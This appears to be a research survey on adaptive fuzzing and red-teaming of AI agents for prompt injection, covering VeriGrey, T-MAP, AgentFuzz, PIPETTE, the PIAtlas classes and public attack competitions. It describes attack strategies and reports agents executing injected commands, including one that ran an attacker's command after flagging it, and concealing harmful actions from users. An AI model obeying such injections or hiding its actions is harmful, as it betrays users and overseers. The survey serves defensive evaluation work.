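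Zhang and colleagues also ran the search against agents with defences in place, using a third of the tasks. One defence, which repeats the user's request after every tool result, cut the simple fuzzer's rate from 41.2% to 17.4% but VeriGrey's only from 69.7% to 65.2%. Another, which lets the agent use only the tools needed for the current task, held VeriGrey to 17.4%. The agent completed 81.7% of ordinary tasks with that defence and 85.0% without it. A classifier that looked for injected text held VeriGrey to 21.6% but cut ordinary task completion to 50.4%. Similarly, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, concluded from its early experiments on agent hijacking that evaluations need to be adaptive.

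### Using the whole run

In *T-MAP* (2026), researchers from KAIST, UCLA and the company DeepAuto.ai gave their program the full record of each run, including the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and the results. The attacker in their experiments is the user, who asks the agent to do something harmful, such as sending phishing emails. The experiments are therefore closer to jailbreaking than to indirect injection, although the researchers measured success by what the agent did with its tools.

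T-MAP keeps a 64-cell grid that stores the best request found for each combination of eight kinds of harm and eight styles of attack. After a run, a model identifies what helped the attack and what stopped it. The program also tracks which tool calls tend to succeed one after another. A judge model then grades the run as a refusal, an error, a partial success or a full success.

The team tested agents built on GPT-5-mini in five settings, each connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to outside tools. After 300 attempts per setting, the best request achieved the full harm in 57.8% of the cells. The rate ranged from 37.5% for a web browser to 84.4% for a file system. The strongest alternative method, which varied successful requests without analysing the runs, reached 32.5%.

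Another alternative also read the full record of each run but used it only to improve the request in the same cell. Its rate was just 15.6%, which suggests that seeing more is not enough by itself. T-MAP also carries lessons from one cell to another. Removing its tally of tool calls lowered its rate from about 58% to 46% and nearly doubled the share of runs that ended in errors, so part of its advantage came from learning which actions would work.

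In *IterInject*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave feedback on injected text as labels describing how each attempt turned out, instead of a plain verdict of success or failure. They report that this method substantially outperformed fixed attacks and earlier adaptive methods on four models.

*Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (Zhu and Yang, 2026) describes TrajRed, a program that compares an agent's tool calls with a reference list of the K calls needed for the attacker's goal. If the agent makes the first M of them in order, possibly with other calls in between, the run scores M/K. TrajRed uses these scores to train the model that writes the attacks. Against an agent built on the small model Qwen3-4B, TrajRed succeeded in 41.8% of tests, compared with 34.9% for the best earlier automatic method.

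Both figures weight four settings equally, although the office setting had 82 test pairs and the Slack messaging setting had only 16. TrajRed did best on Slack, at 77.1%. Weighted by the number of pairs, the two rates would be about 29% and 25%.

The progress score also has a weakness, because it can credit an attack for steps that the user's task already requires. In one of Zhu and Yang's examples, the user asks the agent to find the Slack channel with the fewest messages, and the attacker wants all the channels' messages posted to an outside website. A hand-written attack failed but scored 5/6, because the agent listed the channels and read four of them. The user's request called for those same five steps, so an agent that ignored the attack could have earned the same score. Zhu and Yang found that scores tended to be higher when the user's task and the attacker's goal needed the same tools.

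Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025) reviewed 274 papers for *A Survey on Agentic Security* and concluded that the field lacks universally comparable measures beyond attack success rate. Even attack success rates may not be comparable across the fuzzing studies, because each team counts something different.

| Study | What guides the search | Target model | What the rate counts | Comparison | Result |
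|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (AgentVigil) | Outcome only | o3-mini | Task and goal pairs that at least one text broke | Hand-written attacks, 38% | 71% |
| Wang and colleagues (AgentVigil) | Outcome only | GPT-4o, on websites | Task and goal pairs that at least one text broke | Hand-written attacks, 36% | 70% |
| Zhang and colleagues (VeriGrey) | Order of tool calls | GPT-4.1 | Goals reached at least once in up to 100 runs per user task | Simplified outcome-only fuzzer, 37.7% | 70.7% |
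| *T-MAP* | Whole run | GPT-5-mini | Cells whose best request achieved the full harm | Variation without analysis of runs, 32.5% | 57.8% |
| Zhu and Yang (TrajRed) | Progress along the attacker's path | Qwen3-4B | Successful tests, averaged over four settings | Best earlier automatic method, 34.9% | 41.8% |

### Working agents and newer models

The models in the table are all old or small. Two of the studies also tested models that were among the strongest available in early 2026.

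Zhang and colleagues tried VeriGrey on the OpenClaw agent, a personal assistant that users extend with downloadable "skills", each consisting of a script and a description of how to use it. From 74 skills that security scanners had flagged, they chose ten whose malicious behaviour would show up in the agent's records. Only one of the ten original skills got OpenClaw to misbehave, whichever model it ran on. After VeriGrey rewrote the skills, with up to 20 runs for each, ten worked with Kimi-K2.5, nine with Claude Opus 4.6 and eight with GPT-5.2.

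All three models would have seemed fairly safe if tested only with the original skills, but a short adaptive search overturned that result. The test used ten selected skills, so it can't give a general failure rate. In one case, OpenClaw recognised the skill's description as a likely attack, then ran the attacker's command anyway. A tester who read only the agent's comments might have recorded a successful defence.

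The team also tested Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, which was then running on Gemini 2.5 models. An attacker controlled one of the agent's outside tools while the agent fixed a bug. VeriGrey achieved nine of the attacker's ten goals, and the simpler fuzzer achieved six. When the agent had access only to the tools the task needed, those figures fell to five and three. The experiment used a single bug report. It also let the agent act without asking permission, so a user who checked each command could have stopped some of the attacks.

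*T-MAP* tested its search against nine further models, all in the setting where the agent can execute code. The search did better than the two alternatives tested on every model, including GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 refused relatively often, while Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi-K2.5 and GLM-5 were easier to exploit. Leading developers have since released newer models, so these results can't establish how well today's strongest agents would resist such attacks.

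AI companies also run automated searches on their own systems. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reported that OpenAI's internal red-teaming system had found injections that agents copied into their own emails and files, spreading them much as a computer worm spreads. OpenAI disclosed the finding on 25 September and said it would train future models against this behaviour. It had seen no effects outside simulated tool calls.

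### Fuzzing inside a browser

Most of these experiments simulate the agent's environment. Cohen (2025), in *In-Browser LLM-Guided Fuzzing*, designed a fuzzer that runs in a real web browser instead. It opens each hostile page in an isolated tab and asks the agent to process it, for example by summarizing it. The agent therefore reads the page as the browser presents it, including text hidden from human visitors. Every page contains a link that the agent has no reason to click, and the fuzzer counts a click as a successful attack. It then uses the result to write the next page.

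The planted link makes judging simple, since the agent either clicked it or didn't. But it can only reveal attacks that end in a click. Cohen considers page summaries especially risky, because a hostile page could insert false information that the user would trust. The test would miss such a summary if the agent wrote it without clicking the link.

The paper's headline numbers are not evidence about real products. In the abstract, Cohen states that even the best-performing AI browsers and extensions failed in 58–74% of cases by the tenth round of fuzzing. In the body, Cohen calls the same figures "illustrative" and "projected" and explains that the test agent was an in-house simulation. Readers can judge the fuzzing design, but they would need a test on named browsers to know how often it succeeds.

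### Code flaws reached through an agent

Fuzzing can also find ordinary programming mistakes in the software around the model. Some agents contain a function that runs text as code or sends it to a database as a command. If a user's input can reach that function through the model without a proper check, an attacker may be able to take over the server. ATLAS lists these paths under Call Chains.

In *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built AgentFuzz to look for these flaws. It first examines the agent's code for dangerous functions and the paths that lead to them. A language model then writes ordinary requests that should make the agent use the right tool, and AgentFuzz adjusts them according to how close each run came to the dangerous function. When a request reaches the function, AgentFuzz inserts a harmless test value and checks whether it arrives intact.

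In tests on 20 popular open-source agents, all using GPT-4o, AgentFuzz found 34 previously unknown flaws in 14 of them. The researchers confirmed every flaw by hand. An earlier tool, which analyses code for suspicious paths and checks them with ready-made prompts, found ten of the 34 and raised 332 false alarms. AgentFuzz needed about two hours of computing time per flaw. By publication, 23 had CVE numbers, the identifiers in the public register of software vulnerabilities.

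A developer can confirm a conventional injection flaw by replaying the request and watching the test value reach a particular line of code. If the function needs a whole number, the developer can make the program reject everything else, and no rewording of the request will get an attack through. Prompt injection can't be fixed by correcting one line of code. The agent may obey an injected instruction in one run and ignore it in the next, so the developer has to measure how often the attack succeeds before and after any change. Blocking one wording leaves countless others, and retraining the model may change its behaviour elsewhere.

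Liu and colleagues found that many developers relied on the model for protection. One agent's instructions told it to reject requests that posed a security risk, but its code had no equivalent check. The researchers could exploit 14 of the 34 flaws only after using known prompt-injection techniques to get past such instructions or the model's own caution. Five required them to escape a code sandbox.

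AgentFuzz also missed some flaws. The researchers examined 83 of the roughly 800 places in the code that it had passed as safe. Four had strict checks that blocked attacks, and 78 were beyond a user's control. The last was a real flaw, in which the agent stored the attacker's text and ran it only during a second exchange. At that rate, there would be about ten missed flaws in the whole set, although a single case is weak evidence. The paper's 97% recall excludes such misses because it counts only flaws that at least one of the two tools found.

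*Autonomy Comes with Costs*, a follow-up presented at the USENIX Security conference, applied the approach to requests that make an agent use up its computing resources. It reports 36 new flaws in 16 of 20 open-source agents, and 15 of the flaws have CVE numbers so far.

### Errors by the automated judge

AgentFuzz and Cohen's browser test can check for one definite event. AgentDojo also uses programs for its checks, which inspect the simulated mailbox or bank account after each run. Success in T-MAP depends on whether a long series of actions amounts to a particular kind of harm, so it uses a language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, as the judge.

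*T-MAP* tested the judge by having people grade 96 runs. The human grades had a correlation of 0.83 with DeepSeek's, and the paper's grade-by-grade comparison also shows strong agreement. Grades from three other language models correlated more closely with DeepSeek's, at 0.89 to 0.97. That could mean the models are more consistent than people, or that they make the same mistakes. Correlation also can't detect a judge that is consistently too generous, because the grades would still rise and fall together.

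Even a small error rate matters in a search, because the program keeps the attempts that the judge grades highest. If a judge wrongly passes 2% of failed attacks, it will pass about six out of 300. If the program keeps only the highest-graded attempt in each cell, those six are likely to survive, while hundreds of correctly graded failures are discarded. DeepSeek also wrote T-MAP's attacks, so the writer and the judge may make the same mistakes about what counts as harm. People would catch more of these errors by checking the surviving attacks than by checking a random sample of all the attempts.

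Programs can also score a run incorrectly, usually because someone defined the goal too narrowly. Suppose the goal is to send invoices to one outside address. If the agent sends them to a different outside address, it has still leaked the data, but a fuzzer will count the run as a failed attack and may discard the text that caused the leak.

### How far a fuzzing result reaches

A fuzzer can find texts that make a particular agent do something testers have defined in advance, usually in a simulated environment. Testers can then replay each attack to see how reliably it works, which is essential when the search counts a goal as reached after a single success. The number of successful texts is a poor guide to the number of weaknesses because many of the texts may repeat the same attack, as Zorz (2026) warns in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*.

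A fuzzing run that finds no successful attacks is harder to interpret than one that does, because the starting collection may have been poor, the helper model may have written weak prompts, or the budget may have been too small. AgentVigil's low success rates on Claude 3.5 Sonnet came from attacks developed against another model. People may also find attacks that a program misses. Gray Swan reported that human attackers broke every model in a competition it organised, which drew more than 272,000 attempts.

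An attack sometimes fails because the agent is too weak to carry it out. Zhu and Yang's smallest target, Qwen3-0.6B, carried out the attacker's goal in 0.1% of tests, but it also completed only 10.2% of ordinary tasks. The attack success rate rose to 41.8% for the 4-billion-parameter version, which completed 30.8% of ordinary tasks, and fell to 18.7% for the 14-billion-parameter version. Upgrading a weak agent that appears safe may therefore make it easier to exploit.

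Fuzzers also miss harms that nobody thought to define. VeriGrey's experiments covered single sessions, so they would not reveal a false note in the agent's memory that affects its behavior a week later. Testing for this would require a new check and a test environment that preserves the agent's memory between sessions.

The simulation can also overstate how well an attack would work. *T-MAP* notes that deployed agents often have permission checks, requests for user confirmation and limits on what their tools accept, any of which might stop an attack that worked in the laboratory. To find out, testers would have to repeat the attack on a contained copy of the deployed agent with those protections switched on.

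## Whether more successful attacks mean more weaknesses found

Developers often retrain an agent on the successful attacks that an automated search finds. Security staff call this combination of attack and repair purple-teaming. If most of the attacks exploit the same weakness, retraining may fix that one and leave others open, even when the collection is large. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) tested this by retraining the same models on collections from different automated red-teamers.

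### Two collections of attacks

The researchers began with two published tools, PISmith, from the paper of the same name (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026), and RL-Hammer, from *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025). Like TrajRed, both tools train the model that writes the attacks. They use reinforcement learning. The model writes a group of attacks for one task, earns a reward for each attack that works, and becomes more likely to write texts like those that earned more than the group's average reward.

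Both tools attacked Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on 560 training tasks, each pairing a user's request with an attacker's goal. PISmith succeeded at least once on 385 tasks (68.75%), and RL-Hammer on 187 (33.39%). PISmith also collected more successful texts (7,132 against 4,282) in about half as many attempts (16,000 against 32,000).

He and colleagues then retrained one copy of Qwen3-4B on each collection, rewarding it for completing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's. They tested both copies on 40 AgentDojo tasks, using three attacks that neither copy had seen in training. ChatInject is a static attack that imitates chat formatting. The other two, TAP and a genetic search, are adaptive and can make about 250 attempts per task. When each copy faced the attack that worked best against it, the one trained on PISmith's larger collection failed on 47.5% of the tasks,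 and the one trained on RL-Hammer's failed on 27.5%.

The team repeated the comparison with a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, and a second way of retraining, in which the agent imitates recordings of correct behaviour. The table shows how many of the 40 tasks the strongest attack against each retrained agent succeeded on. The last column gives results for the team's own red-teamer, which rewards new strategies.

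| Model and retraining method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four setups.

### How strong the comparison is

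The main result is 19 lost tasks compared with 11. If these came from two separate samples of 40, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.475 × 0.525/40 + 0.275 × 0.725/40), or about 10.6 percentage points. The 95% interval would then run from about −1 to +41 points, which narrowly includes zero, meaning no difference.

But the samples are not separate, because both agents faced the same 40 tasks. Only the tasks where attacks succeeded against one agent and failed against the other are evidence of a difference. If attacks succeeded against the PISmith agent on the same 11 tasks as the other agent plus eight more, all eight disagreements would point the same way, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. If attacks succeeded on entirely different tasks for the two agents, the split would be 19 to 11, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about 20% of the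 time. The totals don't show which case is closer to the truth.

These calculations account only for chance in which tasks ended up in the test, but training also involves chance. Wen et al. found that RL-Hammer can settle on a different strategy when it starts from a different random seed, so a second run might give the agent better or worse attacks to learn from. He et al. report one result for each combination.

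The pattern across setups is weaker evidence than it first appears. Apart from the eight-task gap, the differences are only one or two tasks, and one of them favours PISmith. Chance could produce such a split, since four coin tosses give at least three heads 31% of the time. The two Llama setups are also a poor test of the effect of collection size, because the collections were nearly equal, with 1,783 texts from PISmith and 1,671 from RL-Hammer. One collection was much larger only on Qwen3-4B, where the agent trained on it did much worse after reinforcement learning and slightly better after imitation.

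The rates would not apply to ordinary use, because He and colleagues chose the 40 tasks after static attacks had already succeeded on them against an undefended Qwen3-4B. Zorz therefore calls the evaluation a stress test on known weak spots.

Part of the gap might also come from differences in the agents' capability, since a less capable agent can fail at the attacker's task too. After reinforcement learning, the PISmith agent completed 59 of 97 ordinary tasks and the RL-Hammer agent 53, compared with 60 for the original model. The two trained agents differ by only six tasks, so capability is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

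The experiment therefore gives good reason to doubt that more successful attacks lead to a better defence. PISmith succeeded on twice as many training tasks against Qwen3-4B, but the resulting agent was not clearly safer. The stronger claim, that the larger collection made the agent more vulnerable, rests mostly on one comparison.

### One strategy in many wordings

He and colleagues think the extra successes were mostly repeats. Once an attack-writing model finds a strategy that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it can earn the full reward by reusing that strategy on the next task, so the reward doesn't encourage it to look for another. An agent retrained on thousands of versions of one strategy may learn to resist that strategy but few others.

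Both tools encourage variety only in the text of their attacks. PISmith rewards its model for less predictable word choice when the writing becomes too uniform. This reward is strongest while most attacks fail and shrinks as more succeed, so it encourages less exploration once the model has found something that works. Yin and colleagues built PISmith to find out whether attackers can get past a defence, and this design suits that purpose because one reliable strategy is enough to show that they can.

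Wen and colleagues had already seen that a model can score well on a measure of variety without changing its strategy. They tried several extra rewards for variety in RL-Hammer. Without them, a language model rated the similarity of the attacks at 0.96. With a reward for differences in overall meaning, the rating fell to 0.01, and the attacks still worked 99% of the time. But when the researchers read the texts, they found that the attack model had put irrelevant questions in front of the same core attack. With a reward for differences in wording, it changed capital letters and swapped words.

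Such measures fail because they compare whole texts. A hostile email asking an agent to forward invoices and another asking it to cancel a hotel booking could share almost no words and still rely on the same false claim that the user's task is finished. Names, account numbers and other task details make the emails look more different than they are. A single text can also combine several strategies, which one similarity score can't show.

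He et al. tried to measure the strategies directly. A language model described how each successful text had redirected the agent, leaving out the details of the task. The researchers grouped these descriptions into a short list of recurring strategies, and a second model graded from 0 to 1 how fully the list explained unseen ChatInject attacks. If a tool kept finding new strategies, its score should have kept rising during training. RL-Hammer's score instead levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama. PISmith's stopped improving or fell after the first two of nine checks.

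This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it. ChatInject is only one family of attacks, and nobody has compared the grading model's scores with human judgments. A language-model judge had already been an unreliable measure of variety in RL-Hammer's case. Repetition also seems to have affected both tools, so it can't by itself explain why PISmith's agent did worse than RL-Hammer's, though it can explain why PISmith's extra successes added little. He and colleagues don't claim that poor coverage of strategies was the only cause.

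### Rewarding new strategies

PIPETTE, the proposed remedy, gives the attack-writing model a bonus when a successful attack uses a strategy that the existing list explains poorly. Failed attacks get no bonus, so the model isn't rewarded for novel nonsense. The list grows during training and keeps its older entries, so the model gets little bonus for returning to an old strategy.

PIPETTE broke 70.54% of the training tasks on Qwen3-4B and collected 8,299 successful attack texts, more than either of the other tools. Its collection also produced the safest agent in all four setups. A large collection therefore still led to a good defence when the tool also searched for new strategies.

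However, some of PIPETTE's advantage might have come from trying each task more often. It worked on 12 tasks at each training step and the other tools worked on four, so over a full run it tried each task about five times on average, and the others about twice.

The complete system also changes how the agent learns to defend itself. Before acting, the agent checks whether the latest tool result contains instructions and whether each planned tool call serves the user's request. During training, it receives feedback on individual words as well as the final outcome, which helps it learn to ignore attacks without abandoning the user's task.

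He et al. tested the full system with five static attacks on 420 AgentDojo tasks each. They also ran the adaptive searches against three of the four models on the 40 weak tasks. Each cell gives the result before and after PIPETTE.

| Model | Average success of static attacks | Tasks lost to the genetic search, of 40 | Ordinary tasks completed, of 97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 33.3% → 0.5% | not reported | 60 → 63 |
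| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5% → 0.4% | 7 → 1 | 39 → 40 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 17.7% → 0.5% | 28 → 2 | 91 → 90 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.3% → 2.2% | 37 → 4 | 49 → 48 |

Benign utility hardly changed. It had been worse for the agents trained on RL-Hammer's and PISmith's attacks, especially after imitation. On Llama, imitation had reduced the number of ordinary tasks completed from 39 to 15 or 16, so the agent may have seemed safer partly because it could no longer do much.

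While under attack from the genetic search, the PIPETTE version of Qwen3.6-27B completed 36 of the 40 users' tasks, compared with 39 for the undefended version.

Static tests alone would have made SecOPD, an earlier defence for Qwen3.6-27B, look as strong as PIPETTE. Both kept the average success rate of static attacks to about 0.5%, but the genetic search succeeded against SecOPD on 12 of the 40 weak tasks and against PIPETTE on two.

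Even the adaptive tests had limits. The searches used a small model to write the attacks, stopped after about 250 attempts per task and had no instructions specific to PIPETTE. An attacker who knew about the agent's two checks could target them directly. TAP failed on all 40 tasks against the PIPETTE version of Llama, but with so few tasks, its true success rate on similar ones could still be as high as 7% at 95% confidence.

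PIPETTE also attacks only the original model and then retrains it once, so it can't find weaknesses that appear after the retraining. OpenAI's GPT-Red instead learns through self-play, in which attacker and defender train against each other. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) report in *GPT-Red* that robustness improved when they scaled up the attacker's search, the self-play training and the range of training environments together. OpenAI used the result to harden GPT-5.6. The improvement in robustness doesn't contradict He and colleagues, because the scaling also gave the attacker new situations to work in.

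### Six ways an injection can work

PIPETTE's list of strategies comes from the attacks one tool found, so it can't show what the tool missed. In October 2026, Damianakis and Psounis published a broader classification, PIAtlas, which covers the ways an attacker can construct an injection. It leaves out what the attacker wants and how the text reaches the agent, because either can change while the construction stays the same.

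They merged twenty public datasets to see which constructions researchers had been testing. The combined set had 868,374 records, but 49% were exact copies of other records. Removing the copies left 444,498 attack instructions. Almost all of one source, TaskTracker, was copies, and it shrank from 321,888 records to 4,190.

A set of distinct attack texts can also have very little variety. Agent Security Bench (ASB), a widely used benchmark, contributed 2,000 distinct templates, or reusable attack texts, but these were five basic forms, each repeated with 400 tool names.

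PIAtlas has six classes, one for each part of an injection that an attacker can change while still asking for the same thing. Damianakis and Psounis used a language model to label 4,663 templates from benchmarks and a random sample of 4,000 from LLMail-Inject, a competition in which people attacked a defended email assistant. One of them also labelled 300 of the templates without seeing the model's answers. The percentages below are corrected using those human labels. They add up to more than 100% because one attack can belong to several classes.

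| Class | What the attacker changes | Benchmark templates | Competition templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | 99% | 99% |
| Structural spoofing | Where the text seems to come from | 34% | 76% |
| Obfuscation | How easy the text is to inspect | 5% | 63% |
| Social engineering | The reason given for complying | 28% | 59% |
| Scenario framing | The situation or role the model is told to assume | 13% | 5% |
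| Output coercion | The form the response must take | 8% | 13% |

Common agent benchmarks cover only part of this range. If a class counts as covered when it appears in at least 5% of a benchmark's templates, AgentDojo covers four of the six classes, while ASB and InjecAgent cover two each. None of the three has a template that uses scenario framing. He and colleagues ran PIPETTE's static tests on AgentDojo and ASB, so its low rates there are weak evidence about the missing classes. The adaptive searches could have used any class, but they ran on far fewer tasks.

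Competition attackers relied much more on structural spoofing, obfuscation and social engineering than the benchmarks did. The evidence is strongest for obfuscation, which no benchmark uses in more than 30% of its templates and most use in 15% or fewer. The gap for structural spoofing varies more between benchmarks, since the technique appears in 94% of AgentDojo's templates but only 20% of InjecAgent's.

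The competition figures show that people attacking a defended assistant often tried obfuscation. Most submissions failed, and the figures can't show that obfuscation works better than other methods. The sample also comes from a single contest about email, and attackers of a coding agent might behave differently. Even so, testing a defence only on ASB would include none of the obfuscated attacks that these competitors commonly tried.

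Damianakis and Psounis recommend that benchmarks report the share of attacks in each class and include some from adaptive attackers. They also suggest that red teams use the classes to plan their searches, but they have not yet tested whether this finds more weaknesses than an unguided search. Trying all six classes would not make a test complete, because each contains many techniques and models differ in which ones they resist.

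### What to report besides the number of successes

An ATLAS identifier doesn't reveal repetition. Thousands of copies of one injection and thousands of different injections would both come under AML.T0051. A developer or vendor that reports "thousands of successful attacks" should therefore also disclose:

- how many attempts the team made, and how many different tasks the attacks broke out of how many tried;
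- how many attacks remain after removing exact copies and simple rewordings;
- how many strategies they used, how common the most frequent one was, and who or what sorted them;
- which classes of attack the team tried without success, and which it never tried;
- if the developer retrained the agent, how it performed against new static and adaptive attacks on unfamiliar tasks;
- how many ordinary tasks the agent completed before and after retraining.

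For PISmith's run on Qwen3-4B, the first item would read "7,132 successes in 16,000 attempts, breaking 385 of 560 tasks." This is more informative than the number of successes alone, but a buyer would still need the number of strategies to judge whether the developer had found many weaknesses or the same one thousands of times.

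## Public competitions with human attackers

In a public competition, people attack AI agents, often for prize money, and the organisers keep the attempts for study. *LLMail-Inject* (2025), the contest against defended email assistants, drew 839 participants and 208,095 distinct submissions. Gray Swan, an AI security company, has published results from two larger competitions that covered many models and several kinds of agent. One ran in March and April 2025, and the other, published in March 2026, covered only indirect prompt injection.

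### The 2026 competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week competition in which 464 participants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios for $40,000 in prizes. The agent used tools for tasks such as shopping or home automation in 18 scenarios, worked on code in 15, and operated a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard in eight. Every scenario started partway through a conversation, after the user had made an ordinary request and the agent had begun work on it. The attacker controlled part of the last email, file or web page the agent had read. The agent then had one turn to respond, during which it could make several tool calls.

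An attack succeeded only if the agent carried out a particular harmful action and its final answer showed no sign of it. In one scenario, the user asks about urgent emails, and the attacker controls a marketing email meant to make the agent mark a message about an important deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the agent does this but mentions the strange instruction, the attack fails. Dziemian and colleagues added the concealment condition because users tend to see only the final answer, and few could spot a problem in a long log of tool calls.

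Two automated judges scored the attacks. A program compared the agent's tool calls or clicks with the target action. A language model then read the agent's visible response and graded it from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, with a threshold of 7. One criterion was concealment, and some scenarios also required the agent to give the user a false explanation. Only 32 of the 41 scenarios used both judges. Seven used only the program and two used only the language model, so scoring in those nine didn't check the two conditions separately.

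The concealment condition makes the published rates lower than the rates of harmful action. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those cases also passed the second judge, a language model, which gives the published rate of 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 had a published rate of 0.5%, but only 24% of its harmful actions passed the second judge, so it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. The rates of harmful action are more relevant to a company that would lose money whether or not the user noticed.

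### Attempts, submissions and copies

Participants could try an attack and see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit the attempt for judging. After removing duplicates, the organisers had 271,588 attempts, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes, a success rate of 3.2% per attempt or 12.8% per submission. Dziemian and colleagues report rates per attempt, so their totals include rough drafts that participants never submitted.

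The organisers treated two attacks as duplicates only if their texts were identical and they targeted the same model in the same scenario, so changing one character made a new attack. The 8,648 successful attacks therefore represent far fewer separate ideas. One participant wrote a group of 63 nearly identical texts that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. These texts presented the conversation as a simulation, a form of scenario framing.

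The final results covered 37 scenarios, after the organisers left out four from a pilot round. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in all 37 and Opus 4.5 in 13. Attacks succeeded most often on agents with ordinary tools (4.8%), followed by computer-use agents (3.1%) and coding agents (2.5%). Dziemian and colleagues suggest that coding agents did better because their scenarios used transcripts of real coding sessions, which may resemble the models' safety training.

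General ability predicted security poorly. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on a test of graduate-level science, but attacks succeeded in 8.5% of attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% against Kimi K2. The developer's training methods seemed to matter more.

### Attacks that carried over between models

To test whether an attack on one model would work on another, the organisers selected 2,679 successful attacks, up to nine for each combination of model and scenario. They replayed these on all 13 models and two others. Qwen3 VL 235B was the most vulnerable, with 53% of the attacks succeeding, compared with 2.5% for Opus 4.5.

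The 44 selected attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44–81% of the time on the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen almost never worked on the strongest models (0% on Opus 4.5 and 1% on Sonnet 4.5). Attacks developed on a weak model may therefore be of little use against a strong one, but those that beat the strongest model also threaten most of the others.

Dziemian and colleagues think attacks on the strongest models exploit a more basic weakness in how language models follow instructions. The choice of scenarios could also explain part of the pattern, because all 44 attacks on Opus 4.5 came from the few scenarios where it had failed. Those scenarios may have been easier to attack on any model. Comparing attacks within the same scenario would help separate the two explanations.

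Many successful attacks also failed when the organisers replayed them on the same model. They had judged each attack only once per model, so some successes were partly luck, and some attacks recorded as failures might have worked on a second try.

### The 2025 competition

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger contest with $171,800 in prizes. Participants succeeded in 27.1% of sessions with indirect injection and 5.7% of those with direct injection.

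The mix of goals doesn't fully explain the gap. For prohibited actions, such as an unauthorised purchase, the rates were 36.8% for indirect attacks and 4.2% for direct ones. For leaks of confidential information, they were 29.8% and 7.8%. But participants chose which kind of attack to try, and the scenarios differed, so these figures don't measure how much harder it would be to deliver the same request directly.

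| | 2025 competition | 2026 competition |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Attacks allowed | direct and indirect | indirect only |
| Successful result | agent breaks a rule | agent takes a harmful action and hides it |
| Published rate | 27.1% indirect, 5.7% direct | 0.5–8.5%, depending on the model |
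| Unit | user session | attempt |

Most of the apparent improvement in agent safety within a year, from 27.1% to 8.5%, could come from the choice of unit. One session can contain several attempts, so the same number of successes gives a higher rate per session than per attempt. Dividing all the successes in 2025 by all the attempts gives about 3.4%, close to the 3.2% for 2026. *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou's talk about the arena's results, reports one violation every 25 chats, or 4%.

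The similar success rates per attempt aren't evidence that security stayed the same, either. The 2026 attackers had a harder task because they had to hide what the agent did. The 2025 total includes direct attacks, which succeeded less often. The scenarios, the judges and nearly all the models also changed. To measure a trend, the organisers would need to run old and new models in the same scenarios and give attackers equal time to work on each model.

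### One attempt and many attempts

A low success rate per attempt can still be dangerous because attackers can try again. If each attempt independently has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%. At 8.5% per attempt, at least one success is almost certain.

Attempts in a competition aren't independent, though, because some scenarios are much harder than others. This makes repetition less effective than the formula predicts. Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts, or an average of 324 per scenario. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, attackers would have beaten it in about 30 of the 37 scenarios, but they beat it in only 13. Some scenarios may have received few attempts, but the gap suggests that the successes were concentrated in scenarios where Opus was weak.

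Learning has the opposite effect, because an attacker studies each response and changes the next attempt, so the hundredth may have a much better chance than the first. In 2026, successes against several models rose faster for a while between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants had found a method that worked and were reusing it. Zou and colleagues warn that attackers' success rate against OpenAI's o3 may be inflated because the model was added to the 2025 competition late, after attackers had practised on other models.

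The 2025 organisers also selected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models. The models broke their rules in 20–60% of scenarios with a single query per scenario, and most did so in nearly all scenarios with ten queries. These figures are far higher than 3.4% because the test left out the failed drafts. They better describe an attacker who has bought or copied a collection of working attacks.

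### Whether the rates are an upper bound

Dziemian and colleagues call their rates "an upper bound on single-turn agent vulnerability". Their attackers could read the conversation before writing the attack, and they knew the exact action the agent had to take. An outsider would have to guess much of this. The organisers also asked developers to switch off any filters that normally screen for attacks.

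In a smaller public challenge, Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email an OpenClaw assistant and try to make it reveal a secret (Willison, 2026). About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and none succeeded. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and had explicit rules against following harmful instructions in emails. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate would be below about 0.05% at 95% confidence. But every attempt targeted the same secret in the same assistant, so the result is weak evidence about other goals or agents.

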